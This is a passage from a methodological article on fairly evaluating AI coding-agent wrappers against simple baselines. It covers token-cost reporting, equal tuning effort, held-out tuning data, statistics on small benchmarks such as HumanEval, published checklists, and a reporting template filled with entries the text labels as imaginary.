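*AI Agents That Matter* separates the needs of researchers from those of buyers. Researchers have good reason to avoid measuring cost in dollars, because prices change and large companies can charge less for the same amount of computation. Buyers care about what they will pay, which technical measures can predict poorly. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, but a chart from Mixtral's developer made their costs look about the same because it was based on the number of parameters each model uses at a time.

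Total tokens can also be a misleading measure of cost, because many providers charge less for input they have recently processed and stored in a cache, and the discount varies. In Liu and Han's experiments, cached input cost 29% of the normal price from one company and 3% from another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model would cost $0.08 per run with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, mostly because much less of Claude Code's input came from the cache.

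A report can serve both sides by listing new input, cached input and output tokens separately, along with the prices and the date. A buyer should also count the one-off cost of tuning. *AI Agents That Matter* describes a tuning method that cut GPT-3.5's running costs on a question-answering task by 53% with similar accuracy. Once tuning is included, the method became cheaper than the standard one after about 1,350 tasks.

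### Equal tuning effort

Unequal tuning can greatly distort a comparison. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which the same coding agent, running the same model, scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Anyone who used the minimal connection for a baseline could have reported a large gain for a rival system.

Equal effort is hard to define because a plain call has few parts to adjust, while a wrapper may have several prompts, a limit on rounds and a temperature. The wrapper's developers could reasonably argue that spending the same number of hours on both systems would leave the wrapper half-finished. They can still try the same number of prompt versions for each system, choose the best version of each on the same problems, and report how many they tried, so that readers can judge whether the baseline had a fair chance.

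Tuning also needs data separate from the final test. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. On HumanEval, that would leave 33 to 49 problems. A score of 90% on 40 problems has a standard error of 4.7 points, which is too large for most comparisons of wrappers. Tuning on another collection, such as MBPP, makes more sense because it leaves all 164 HumanEval problems for the final test. The International Network also asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

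### Whether to use HumanEval at all

The case against using HumanEval is strong for current models. If a model solves 158 of the 164 problems in a single call, a wrapper would have to solve all six remaining problems, without failing any that the model had solved, to get a p-value below 0.05. Contamination and weak hidden tests make even that result hard to interpret.

HumanEval still suits cheap, controlled experiments with smaller or older models. Researchers who use it should score the final programs with HumanEval+ and repeat the main comparison on new problems. Researchers should choose a different benchmark to test a current frontier model or to support a claim about work on large projects.

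Comparisons on harder benchmarks still need statistics. Wang points out that many agent benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 tasks and that Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. Solving one famous open problem would be informative by itself, but once several systems can solve some of the tasks, chance affects the comparison.

### What published checklists cover

Several checklists from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this procedure. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices, and the International Network built its guide partly on that draft. An author checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) is more specific about error bars, requiring authors to state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a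 standard error.

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes a wrapper in seven parts, including its tools, step limits, handling of old text, retry rules and checks. They argue that readers can't treat a score as evidence about the model unless they know which wrapper produced it, though they accept that a wrapper is a real part of any product. They also say that disclosure alone may not stop developers from picking a wrapper that makes their model look good.

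| Source | Main use | Most useful requirement | What a wrapper study should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agents That Matter* | Agent benchmarks | Simple baselines, costs and held-out problems | A paired test |
| International Network | Automated tests of models | Separate tuning data and a log of changes | Details of the wrapper, since the guide leaves agents to other documents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent leaderboards | A full description of the wrapper | A simple retry loop |
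| Liu and Han | Comparisons of coding agents | An unchanged rerun | A retry loop on the same budget |

The biggest gap is the lack of a simple baseline. A developer could fill in a complete Harness Card and test two models in two elaborate wrappers without learning whether either wrapper beats retrying.

### A reporting template

This is how a report on LoopFix might look, with imaginary entries throughout.

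| Item | Entry for LoopFix |
|---|---|
| Question | Does LoopFix beat resampling on the same budget? |
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs, temperature of 0.7, reasoning off |
| Problems and scoring | All 164 HumanEval problems; HumanEval+ tests, run once on each final program |
| Information | Problem description, visible tests and a Python interpreter for both systems; extra visible tests for the three problems without any; no internet access |
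| Budget | At most 10,000 tokens per problem; both systems stop when a program passes the visible tests |
| Tuning | Ten prompt versions for each system, compared on 100 MBPP problems |
| Ladder | 131, 138, 144, 147 and 150 problems solved |
| Main result | 150 against 144; LoopFix alone solved 9 and resampling alone solved 3; exact McNemar p = 0.15 |
| Size of the gain | 3.7 points; 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.8 |
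| Unchanged rerun | LoopFix solved 148 problems, and 8 outcomes changed |
| Wrong programs | 11 of LoopFix's 14 failures had passed the visible tests |
| Average use | 3,100 tokens per problem for LoopFix and 2,200 for resampling, with cached input listed separately |
| Total cost | $1.10 for LoopFix and $0.80 for resampling, at list prices on 1 December 2026 |
| Contamination | Training data unknown; no test on new problems yet |

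The abstract could then report that LoopFix solved six more problems than resampling on the same budget, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It could also include the 19-problem gain over a plain call, as long as it states in the same sentence that better prompting and retries account for 13 of the 19.
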